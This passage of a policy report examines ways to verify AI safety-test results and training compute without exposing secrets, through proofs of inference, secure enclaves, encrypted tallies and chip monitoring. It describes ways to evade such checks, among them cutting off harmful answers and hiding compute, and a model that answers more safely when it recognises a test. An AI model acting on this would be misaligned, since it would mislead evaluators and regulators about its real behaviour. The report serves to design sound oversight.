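The proofs work on whole numbers, while models normally use approximate decimals. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that proving decimal arithmetic directly could take more than 1,200 times as long. Developers therefore run the proofs on a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time.

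Costs have fallen quickly. Sable proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from that 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A thousand such proofs would take about 26 hours and cost $64, so a developer could afford to prove a whole safety test. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 would reveal them completely. A developer that proved 1,000 prompts per round would expose its weights after about 19 rounds.

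Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to catch, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Solberg describes its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second, and each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. Anthropic's collaborators have also proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

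By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither setting shows that the reply is complete, because a truncated reply also passes. This matters little to a customer checking which model she is paying for, but in a safety test D could cut a harmful answer off after its harmless first sentence.

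Proofs of inference have two further disadvantages for a joint count. The developer needs to know the prompts to make a proof, so the evaluator can't hide them from the developer, as it can with an enclave. And if an AI model grades the answers, the developer has to prove the grader's inference as well.

### Cheaper spot checks

Several systems from 2026 save work by checking only a random part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation. The checker picks one output value at random and checks that it follows from the correct weights and the values that feed into it. She then picks one of those values, checks it the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

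Checking isolated values didn't work as well, because the differences between two models mostly show up in the later layers. Checking whole paths caught every model that behaved very differently from the promised one. Committing to a calculation by Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, the checker sees the values she opens, so the method would gradually expose a secret model.

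*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a random selection of layers and has been run on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies random checks to models running in their usual decimal arithmetic, so the developer can run the proof on the model it actually serves. The largest model with a measured proof of a whole response has only 0.6 billion parameters, and that proof took 450 seconds.

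| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | The whole reply |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes | One token by default |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one response | Designed to | A random sample |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | No | Random paths |

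Song designed FlashProve-Next to catch providers that save money, for example by using a smaller model or skipping layers. At the default settings, a provider can replace almost half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. A stricter limit of 10% would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6, and D could still cheat easily. D could change only the first five tokens of a 100-token reply so that it starts with a refusal, then let the real model generate the rest. The model would probably keep refusing, which would turn a harmful answer into a safe one. Song explicitly excludes small changes like this from the guarantee.

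### From the enclave to the bulletin board

Enclaves are currently the more practical way to connect a test to an encrypted tally, since they keep both the model and the prompts secret and can run the grader too. The parts could fit together like this:

1. The developers agree on a program that runs the prompts, grades the answers and encrypts the count. They publish its source code and post its measurement on the bulletin board, along with the trustees' public key. The evaluator posts a hash of its private prompts.
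2. D posts a commitment to the weights of the model it will test.
3. The trustees post a one-time number for D's run, and an independent host starts the enclave with it. D and the evaluator check the attestation. D then sends its weights to the enclave, and the evaluator sends the prompts.
4. The enclave compares the weights and prompts with what D and the evaluator posted. It runs all 1,000 prompts, grades the answers and counts 45 failures.
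5. It encrypts 45 under the trustees' key and makes the range proof.
6. The chip signs a statement containing the program's measurement, the commitment to the model, the hash of the prompts, the one-time number and the encrypted entry. The enclave sends the statement and the proof to the board and erases everything.
7. Anyone can check the signature and the proof. The trustees multiply the five entries and decrypt only the total.

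If D tried to enter 5 instead of 45, the entry would not match the signed statement. The one-time number prevents D from repeating the test until it likes the result. An enclave keeps no memory of earlier runs, so the record of runs has to be on the board. If D cuts the connection halfway, everyone can see a number with no entry beside it, but nobody can tell whether D stopped the test on purpose or a machine failed.

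The enclave also erases the random number used to encrypt the entry. Developers can still announce their counts, but they keep no receipt that others could demand or that they could use to prove a good result.

A simpler design would do without trustees and encrypted entries and send all five counts to one enclave, which would add them up and publish the total. But anyone who broke into that enclave would see all five counts, and anyone who forged its attestation could replace the total with a false one. In the combined design, a break-in at D's enclave exposes only D's data, and a forged attestation lets D falsify only its own entry. The range proof would still keep that entry within the allowed range, as it does without any enclave.

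*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar combination for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. An enclave would run the model and sign a record linking the application, the model, the scoring rules and the score. Bicakci suggests in passing that secure multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption could then combine the scores, but includes neither in the design.

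So far, people have tested the parts separately. Google's pilot ran a secret model on secret prompts, Schnabl and colleagues tied a score to a hashed model, and elections have shown that encrypted tallies work. No one appears to have published a test of an enclave that encrypts its own score for a group of trustees. The encryption and the range proof need little code, so adding them to an enclave is probably the easiest part to build. Opening a frontier developer's code to inspection and running its largest models across many enclaves both look much harder.

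### A different model or a chosen result

The signed statement shows which weights D tested, but D might serve its customers a different model. Bucknall and colleagues see a clear incentive to do this, since a model that does well in a safety test may be less useful commercially. For example, D could train a copy of its model to refuse anything suspicious, submit the copy for testing and sell the original.

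Attestation can help if D also runs its public service in enclaves. The design by Schnabl and colleagues can give each customer a signed statement that her answer came from the model with the published score. Proofs of inference could show the same for a random sample of answers. But the commitment would also have to cover the prompt, the settings and the harness. Song lists a changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a lower reasoning effort among the substitutions customers can't see.

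None of this covers a model without customers. The danger-threshold question applies to all of a developer's models, and the most capable one may be used only inside the company. D can prove that the model it submitted is below the threshold, but no calculation on that model can prove that D doesn't have another. Finding one would require inspectors, whistleblowers or records of D's computing use.

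D can also choose its result before the official run. *Double Blind Evals* recounts that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best one. Picking the best of many runs can lower D's failure count by luck alone. If each of the 1,000 prompts has a 4.5% chance of causing a failure, D will have 45 failures on average, but the best of 27 runs will typically have about 32. One-time numbers stop D from picking among official runs, but D can still test variants on similar prompts outside the enclave and submit whichever does best. Using new private prompts in each round makes this testing less useful.

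### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test item as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

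Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's answers. Suppose D's model gives a harmful answer to 20% of such prompts in ordinary use but only 1% when it detects signs of a test, which it does four times out of five during the evaluation. It would fail about 48 of 1,000 prompts, close to D's actual 45. The enclave would sign that number and the trustees would add it correctly, even though the model's failure rate in ordinary use was about four times as high.

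Enclaves may even make it easier for a model to recognise a test. They block outside connections to protect the secrets, so a model running inside one can't open a web page or send an email. Developers could supply imitation websites and inboxes, but these would have to be convincing. Prompts copied from real use would help with simple questions, though developers would first need to remove users' personal information.

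Evaluators might learn more by examining the model's internal calculations while it answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let them look for suppressed capabilities in this way without copying the weights. The enclaves are ready for use, according to the proposal, but nobody has yet built and tested the tools that would go inside. These tools could produce a second number for each developer to encrypt, such as how often its model showed internal signs of suspecting a test. A low failure count would be more credible if that number were also low.

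## Counting training runs and computing power

Governments have turned to computing power as a measure of AI development partly because a model can't change how many calculations went into training it, whereas it may behave better when it recognises a test. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The usual unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication.

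### What developers could add up

An encrypted tally could count three facts about training: how many computing operations each developer used in a year, how many of its runs exceeded a legal threshold, and how many of those runs included an agreed safety test. Regulators could use the totals to see how fast the industry is growing and whether their thresholds still single out the largest models. Governments that had agreed on a joint limit could check whether they were keeping to it. Developers would like to know their share of the total, but few would want to reveal it, because rivals could then work out how much a developer is investing in its next models.

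Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model takes on extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A California law signed in September 2025 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report large runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Some treaty proposals would ban runs above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list four such caps in *How to Catch a GPU*: one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

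Suppose the five developers count in units of 10^24 operations and use the 10^26 threshold, which is 100 units:

| Developer | Operations in the past year (units) | Runs above 10^26 | Of those, runs with the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 450 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6 | 4 |

The first total is 1,000 units, or 10^27 operations. The trustees couldn't search for an exponent of 10^27, but they can quickly find 1,000, and rounding to whole units keeps the total accurate to within 0.25%. The other totals show that two large runs went ahead without the safety test, but they don't reveal that both runs were D's.

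The developers can also check the columns against each other. Each run above the threshold takes more than 100 units, so D can't have made three of them with only 250 units. Anyone can multiply D's encrypted number of runs by 100 and subtract the result from its encrypted total of operations. D then proves that the difference, here 150, isn't negative. This check catches contradictions between the two numbers, but D could still understate both.

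### What a cap on the total can enforce

If the five agreed to use no more than 1,200 units between them next year and the tally came to 1,300, everyone would know that the group had broken its promise, but nobody could tell who was responsible. Each developer would keep the whole benefit of any extra training and share the blame with four others, so the cap would give none of them much reason to hold back. The total would also come out after the developers had finished the runs and had the models.

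A cap on the total also does not limit the size of any one run. D could buy most of the allowance and use 1,100 units to train a single model, which would exceed all four proposed treaty caps while the group stayed within its limit.

Individual quotas are easier to enforce. If each developer may use 240 units, the range proof can require every entry to lie between 0 and 240. D could not make a valid proof for 450, and everyone would see whose proof was missing. The trustees wouldn't need to decrypt a total. But D could still enter 240 and leave out the other 210 units.

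### No electoral roll for training runs

Election officials start with a list of eligible voters, so they can tell who has voted and reject anyone who isn't on the list. The developers' bulletin board would likewise show if D had posted nothing. But D's entry is a sum of many runs, and nobody outside D has a list of them. If D leaves out 210 units, its proofs are still valid, the total falls to 790 and nothing on the board looks incomplete. The board also wouldn't show that a sixth company had never joined the count.

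Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors have to make three checks that an encrypted tally does not: that declared work was what the developer said it was, that the developer has declared all the work in its known data centres, and that nobody is running hidden ones.

Most proposals try to build the missing list from chips, because chips are easier to count than training runs. But existing records of chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. After further tracing, perhaps a million would still be unaccounted for.

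Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

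A site near that limit can do a lot of training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them could perform up to 315 units in a year, more than Developer B used. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical of real training, they would perform 126 units, enough for a run above California's threshold. The container could pass the strictest treaty cap, 10^24 operations, in less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the owner were actively hiding the site, inspectors couldn't rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

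New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new security devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices.

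With a complete register of chips, inspectors would need to check only a sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculates how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days, assuming 10 million chips worldwide. Enforcing a limit of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 77,000 chip inspections a year, while a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 would take about 6,000. Both figures assume the illegal run reaches at least twice the limit. For chips three times as fast, Shavit estimates that the lower limit would need 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The main weakness is that the register may be incomplete, and inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

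### Counting operations on the chip

In Shavit's proposal, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy for inspectors to check. The developer would later have to produce a training record, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, that explains each hash. A developer that trained a secret model would have hashes it couldn't explain.

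*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resembles a vote tally. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that monitors all data going in and out, counts the chip's operations and signs a receipt for them. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, their receipts could be combined into one for X + Y + Z, and then converted into one showing only that the model took fewer than L operations. Breaking open the enclosure would erase the signing key.

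Combining receipts is difficult because chips constantly pass results to each other, so the same operations can be counted more than once. Suppose chip 1 does 5 operations and sends the result to chips 2 and 3, which do 3 more each. If both pass on a running total of 8, the next chip will add them to get 16, although the true total is 11. The log therefore has to list each chip's contribution separately. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log for a million sources would take about 30 megabytes.

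A developer could also hide operations from the count, for example by doing half the work in one run, saving the results as "training data" and feeding them into a second run that starts counting from zero. To make this harder, the log would record the hash and size of any outside data, so inspectors could ask where it came from. Training a small model on a large one's answers raises a similar problem, because the small model benefits from operations that its own count may leave out. Ansari lists this technique among the ways to stay below a legal threshold.

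Receipts could also support claims about what a developer has not done. Suppose D's registered chips could perform 1,500 units in a year, and D has receipts for 450 units of training, 800 of serving customers and 100 of idle time. The missing 150 units would be enough for a secret run above 10^26. If D could account for all but 50 units, it couldn't have made such a run on those chips. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. D could also encrypt the three figures, and anyone could subtract them from the public capacity. D would then prove that the remainder was below 100 units without revealing how it had divided its chips between training and customers.

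### Watching from outside the chip

Existing chips lack guarantee processors, so several proposals rely on monitoring the data centre instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a building. The developer stores the data, and an auditor can later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the matching records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Splitters in the optical cables let both sides see the hashes, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

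The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the training run itself. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their design does not cover hidden data centres.

Electricity meters are simpler, and data centres already have them. A long training run draws a lot of power steadily, but so do some climate simulations. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from power use and other signals when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator trying to disguise its work.

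Another option is to limit the data links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow ones to the outside. The outside links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the constant updates that large training runs exchange. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. However, developers are learning to train with much less communication. Ansari mentions models with up to 10 billion parameters trained across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of those training runs exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

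### Re-running part of a training run

A training record is useful only if inspectors can tell a real one from a fake. They could check it by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computing power as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces tests that take less.

The developer first hashes all its training data and uses the hash to set the model's random starting values and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data would change both, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset that leads to the same model. The developer also saves copies of the model during training.

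The inspector then uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For any text, the memorisation score is

average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on one training text is 2.9, the score is 0.3. When a developer says it used that text between the fifth and sixth saved copies, the score should jump between those two. If some copies look suspicious, the inspector repeats the training between them and compares the results.

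Choi and colleagues tested a way to check training records on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Checking 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the computation required, not counting any repeated training. The tests detected records that joined two different runs, included invented intermediate copies of the model, or overstated the amount of data used.

Undeclared data is harder to catch, and for a tally of computing power it matters most. The inspector can't calculate memorisation scores for texts that the developer has hidden, so only repeating the training would reveal them. If the developer had slipped a modest amount of extra data into one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments, repeating three segments at random would have caught it only one time in six.

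The test run was also tiny. It took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. A run at California's threshold would take about 15 million times as many. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the model produces its training data during training. The inspector also sees the data, the code and the weights, which rivals would not allow. Choi and colleagues leave confidentiality to future work and suggest a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust.

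### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer could prove mathematically that it carried out each training step as declared, without showing its data to anyone. The proof would also establish the number of steps, and so the number of operations in the run. Such a proof is an ideal input for an encrypted tally, but producing it takes a very large amount of computation.

*zkDL* (2023) reports proving each training step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system took about 15 minutes per step on an image network of similar size. For that kind of network, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that re-running the training was about 220 times as efficient as proving it.

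Researchers have produced proofs for much larger models by proving only fine-tuning in which most of the model stays fixed and the developer trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one system that proves a fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in about two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps on the largest model would take up to three days on one chip, which some developers might accept. If the same ratio held for full training, proving Developer A's 120 units would take as much chip time as 120,000 units of training, or 120 times what all five developers used in the year.

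Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that proving every training step inherently takes more work as the run gets longer, and they look for a way around this. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring how the developer trained the model. The developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this took 131 seconds, counting only the main parts of the calculation. The method is a good way to prove that a particular model meets a standard. Ignoring training makes the proof practical, but it also means the proof can't show whether the developer used 10^25 operations or 10^27, which is the number the tally needs.

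### How soon the methods could be ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026. These are the ones that matter most for counting:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip register | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Limits on data links | Needs engineering outside the chip, speculative inside it |
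| Operation counters on the chip | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | Needs research |

The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner that wants to cheat. A secure version would take chipmakers 18 months to 4 years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another 4 years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one kind of guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips. The two estimates are compatible if adding a device to old chips is as secure as building it into new ones, but nobody has shown that yet.

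The reports disagree more clearly about how long inspectors can rely on the chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect it to spread out in the coming years. Ansari worries that it may spread out before the counters are ready, partly because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. The reports also set different standards for security. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist attacks by governments, while Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

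Baker and colleagues have the most hopeful overall plan, with six layers of verification that could each in principle work alone: features on the chip, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They add that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner. They are also among the few methods that might reveal a hidden site, since an employee may know about D's undeclared run even if satellite images haven't revealed its data centre.

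A regulator dealing with five known companies in one country has an easier task than a treaty body. It can demand invoices, electricity bills and the usage records that cloud providers already keep, and it can punish false reports. These powers may be enough for a domestic tally without new hardware.

### When to add and when to prove

The international proposals mostly describe one party checking another, so they rarely need a joint total. An encrypted tally would be useful where several rivals or states want to know their combined total without revealing their own figures. For example, a dozen countries could publish the total number of computing operations they used for training each year to show whether growth was slowing. With only two countries, the tally would not keep the figures private, because each could subtract its own number from the total to learn the other's.

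Legal duties usually apply to a particular model, and an anonymous total doesn't show which models they cover. Each developer could encrypt the number of operations used in a run and prove whether it is above or below the threshold. If a run took 90 units and the threshold was 100, a range proof from 0 to 99 would show that the run was below the threshold without revealing the exact figure. To identify who was responsible for the two runs without a safety test, the regulator should ask for a signed test record for every large run.

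Encrypted addition could still help with such proofs. A large run may use chips in several data centres, and the developer may not want to reveal how it divided the work. If each site's guarantee processors signed an encrypted count, anyone could combine the counts, and the developer could prove that the sum was below the limit. Petrie and colleagues propose that a trusted processor do this addition. With encrypted counts, outsiders could check the addition themselves and would need to trust only the devices that did the counting.

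## How rival companies have pooled sensitive numbers in practice

Companies in other industries have already pooled secret numbers under encryption, usually trusting each contributor to enter true figures. The closest precedent for the five developers is SCRAM, an MIT platform for sharing figures about cyberattacks. Companies that have been hacked want to know how their defences compare with their rivals', but few want to reveal to those rivals what an attack cost them.

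### The two SCRAM studies

*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the platform. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes the pilot, whose companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. The study used a standard list of nearly 200 security measures and data on about 50 incidents, including their costs and which measures had failed. MIT News reports that seven companies took part, while *Mind the Gap*, a later paper from the same project by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports six.

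Each company encrypted its figures before sending them. SCRAM did the calculations on the encrypted data, and every company then used its own secret key to help decrypt the result. The companies were therefore their own trustees, and any one of them could have blocked the result by refusing to help.

Failures to protect against malware, to block communication over unauthorised ports, and to handle security logs properly each accounted for more than $1 million in losses. Every company said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them caused many of the largest losses. Daniel Weitzner, one of the researchers, took this to mean that even well-understood defences can fail. Some companies may also have overstated how well they blocked the ports. The researchers could not check this against the companies' records because they had only totals.

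Reynolds and colleagues ran a larger study with 25 members of an ISAO, an industry group whose members exchange information about security threats. The firms had combined annual revenue of $23 billion, and the paper keeps the group's name secret. Each firm rated how fully it had implemented 22 measures against ransomware, such as testing backups. It also entered its incidents from January 2021 to June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000, with the losses and up to five failed measures for each. The software added up the encrypted spreadsheets cell by cell, and the researchers received only the results:

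| Result | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Average rating for each measure | 22 |
| Firms giving each of four possible ratings, by measure | 88 |
| Number of incidents | 1 |
| Times each measure failed | 22 |
| Total losses | 1 |
| Losses attributed to each measure | 22 |
| Incidents in each of five size bands | 5 |

All 161 numbers come from addition, with slots for the ratings and size bands like the developers' slots for ranges of failures.

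The firms reported four incidents and $580,000 in losses over two and a half years. That is 0.064 incidents per firm per year at an average cost of $145,000, so an average firm could expect to lose $9,280 a year. Failures to evaluate employees' security skills accounted for $325,000, more than half of the total. Each firm also received a spreadsheet for privately comparing its own ratings with the group's. This was probably the main attraction, since regulators and boards increasingly expect companies to assess their cyber risk and few companies have outside figures for comparison.

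The firms rated themselves, and Reynolds and colleagues expect that they applied the scale somewhat differently. The software checked each spreadsheet before accepting it. Researchers normally also look for strange values and ask about them, but here they couldn't see individual values. Suppose a firm with a $300,000 loss had entered 300 because it thought the column was in thousands. The total would have come out at about $280,000 instead of $580,000, and nobody would have had reason to doubt it. A proof that each loss lies within the size band the firm ticked would catch that mistake, but not a loss that the firm left out.

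The researchers also had to use their judgement to forecast how much more a badly protected firm would lose, because the totals don't show which firms had the losses. They assumed that poor security went with large losses, and assigned a loss of $450,000 to a firm 30% below the average. The total and the size bands they describe would allow a largest loss of anywhere from $265,000 to $500,000. Their forecast that a poorly protected firm would lose $49,723 a year, more than five times the average, depends on these guesses.

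With better planning, data could have replaced one of the guesses. Each firm could have encrypted the product of its security score and its losses, much as the developers can encrypt the squares of their counts, and the total would have shown whether the two were correlated. Reynolds and colleagues say that tools for measuring such correlations were still in development.

The firms were surprised that the losses were so small. Several suspected that the companies that joined were the most careful ones, and the researchers agree that this is likely. A joint count of AI test failures could have the same bias if the developers with the best results joined first. SCRAM's team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, enough to estimate in dollars the risk that a particular defence would fail. There aren't that many frontier developers, so they would have to limit a joint count to simpler questions.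 Even simple totals can reveal individual figures, as Magrefty showed for SCRAM.

### Wages, telecoms and sugar beet

Employers in Greater Boston have used secure multiparty computation to measure the pay gap between men and women. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) dates the first survey to 2015. According to CDEI's *Repository of Use Cases*, a British government collection, the number of participating employers rose from 69 in 2016 to 123 in 2019, when they supplied data on 136,437 employees, or 13% of the area's workforce. The repository attributes the growth to confidentiality and partly to a familiar spreadsheet into which staff could paste their data.

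The employers had good reason to want confidentiality, since a company's pay data could be evidence of discrimination. *McFIL* (2023) explains that the system let companies measure the pay gap together without any of them having to reveal that it was at fault. The surveys found a larger gap than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. If employers with something to hide stayed away, the true gap may be larger still. The yearly results are also harder to compare because the participating employers change, and a new one can move the average even if nobody's pay changes.

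In Estonia, 17 technology and telecoms companies pooled their main financial figures after their trade association proposed it in 2011. Because members had worried about showing these figures to competitors, the association brought in a security firm, Cybernetica, whose software split each company's data among three computing parties. None of the three could read the figures alone, and the association received only the final analysis. Of these cases, this one's membership is the most similar to that of a joint count by AI developers, since the companies competed directly and their own trade association organised the exercise.

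The Danish sugar-beet auction of 2008 was much larger, with about 1,200 farmers. The EU had cut its subsidies for beet, and farmers needed a way to trade the contracts that set how much each could grow. The system worked out the price at which supply matched demand while keeping every bid secret. Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, bought the whole crop, and it could have used a farmer's bid to judge how profitable the farm was and negotiate future prices accordingly. In a survey, 80% of the farmers said that confidentiality mattered to them. Danisco was still one of the three parties that computed the price together, but it could not read a bid from its part of the data alone. *Empowering SMPC* (2023) describes the other two parties only as organisations.

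A farmer's bid is a commitment to trade at the stated price, so it can't be false in the way that a failure count can. The figures pooled in Boston, Estonia and SCRAM could have been false. Those contributors had little to gain by lying, since a slightly better industry average would not have benefited any one of them much, and that probably kept them fairly honest. AI developers have more reason to lie if they expect a bad total to lead to new regulation.

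### Letting one outsider see everything

Rivals can instead show everything to an organisation they all trust. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this in early 2026 for the *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR set out to assess each company as a whole, including the models it used only internally, over four weeks.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. It also shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its technology was improving. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks of its own. It also drew on the work of a METR researcher who had spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get around the software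 that monitors the company's agents.

METR then wrote a private report for each participant. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could publish, and could have a fact removed or reported without their name. METR wrote the public report from what remained. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections, but they had no right to approve the text, although some companies had that right in earlier evaluations. The finished report ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

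METR acknowledges that this process was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave without any announcement at any point before it approved its non-public information for the report. METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and the report left out some supporting detail without a note. METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered weak and not very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

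Because companies can leave silently, the list of participants is hard to interpret. METR also names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. That may refer to separate work, but outsiders cannot tell.

### More access and more redactions

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't simply publish its evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

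METR's publication terms have varied by project. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal Anthropic document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what was missing.

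More access can leave the public with less evidence to examine, because the most informative facts are often the ones a company most wants to keep from its rivals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect, because she doubts that safety standards can develop that way. She also points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. That is also a problem for an encrypted count, which needs a precise question in advance, while an assessor like METR can start with whatever evidence the companies have.

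### What the intermediary has to protect

An organisation that sees several companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers and spies, and SCRAM's creators gave this as a reason for their design. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports their argument that companies could previously pool such data only through a trusted third party, which somebody could break into.

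METR (2026) reports that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees practise dealing with awkward questions, partly because even a denial can reveal information. For instance, if METR staff denied having access to one company's new model, a listener could start to narrow down whose model they did have.

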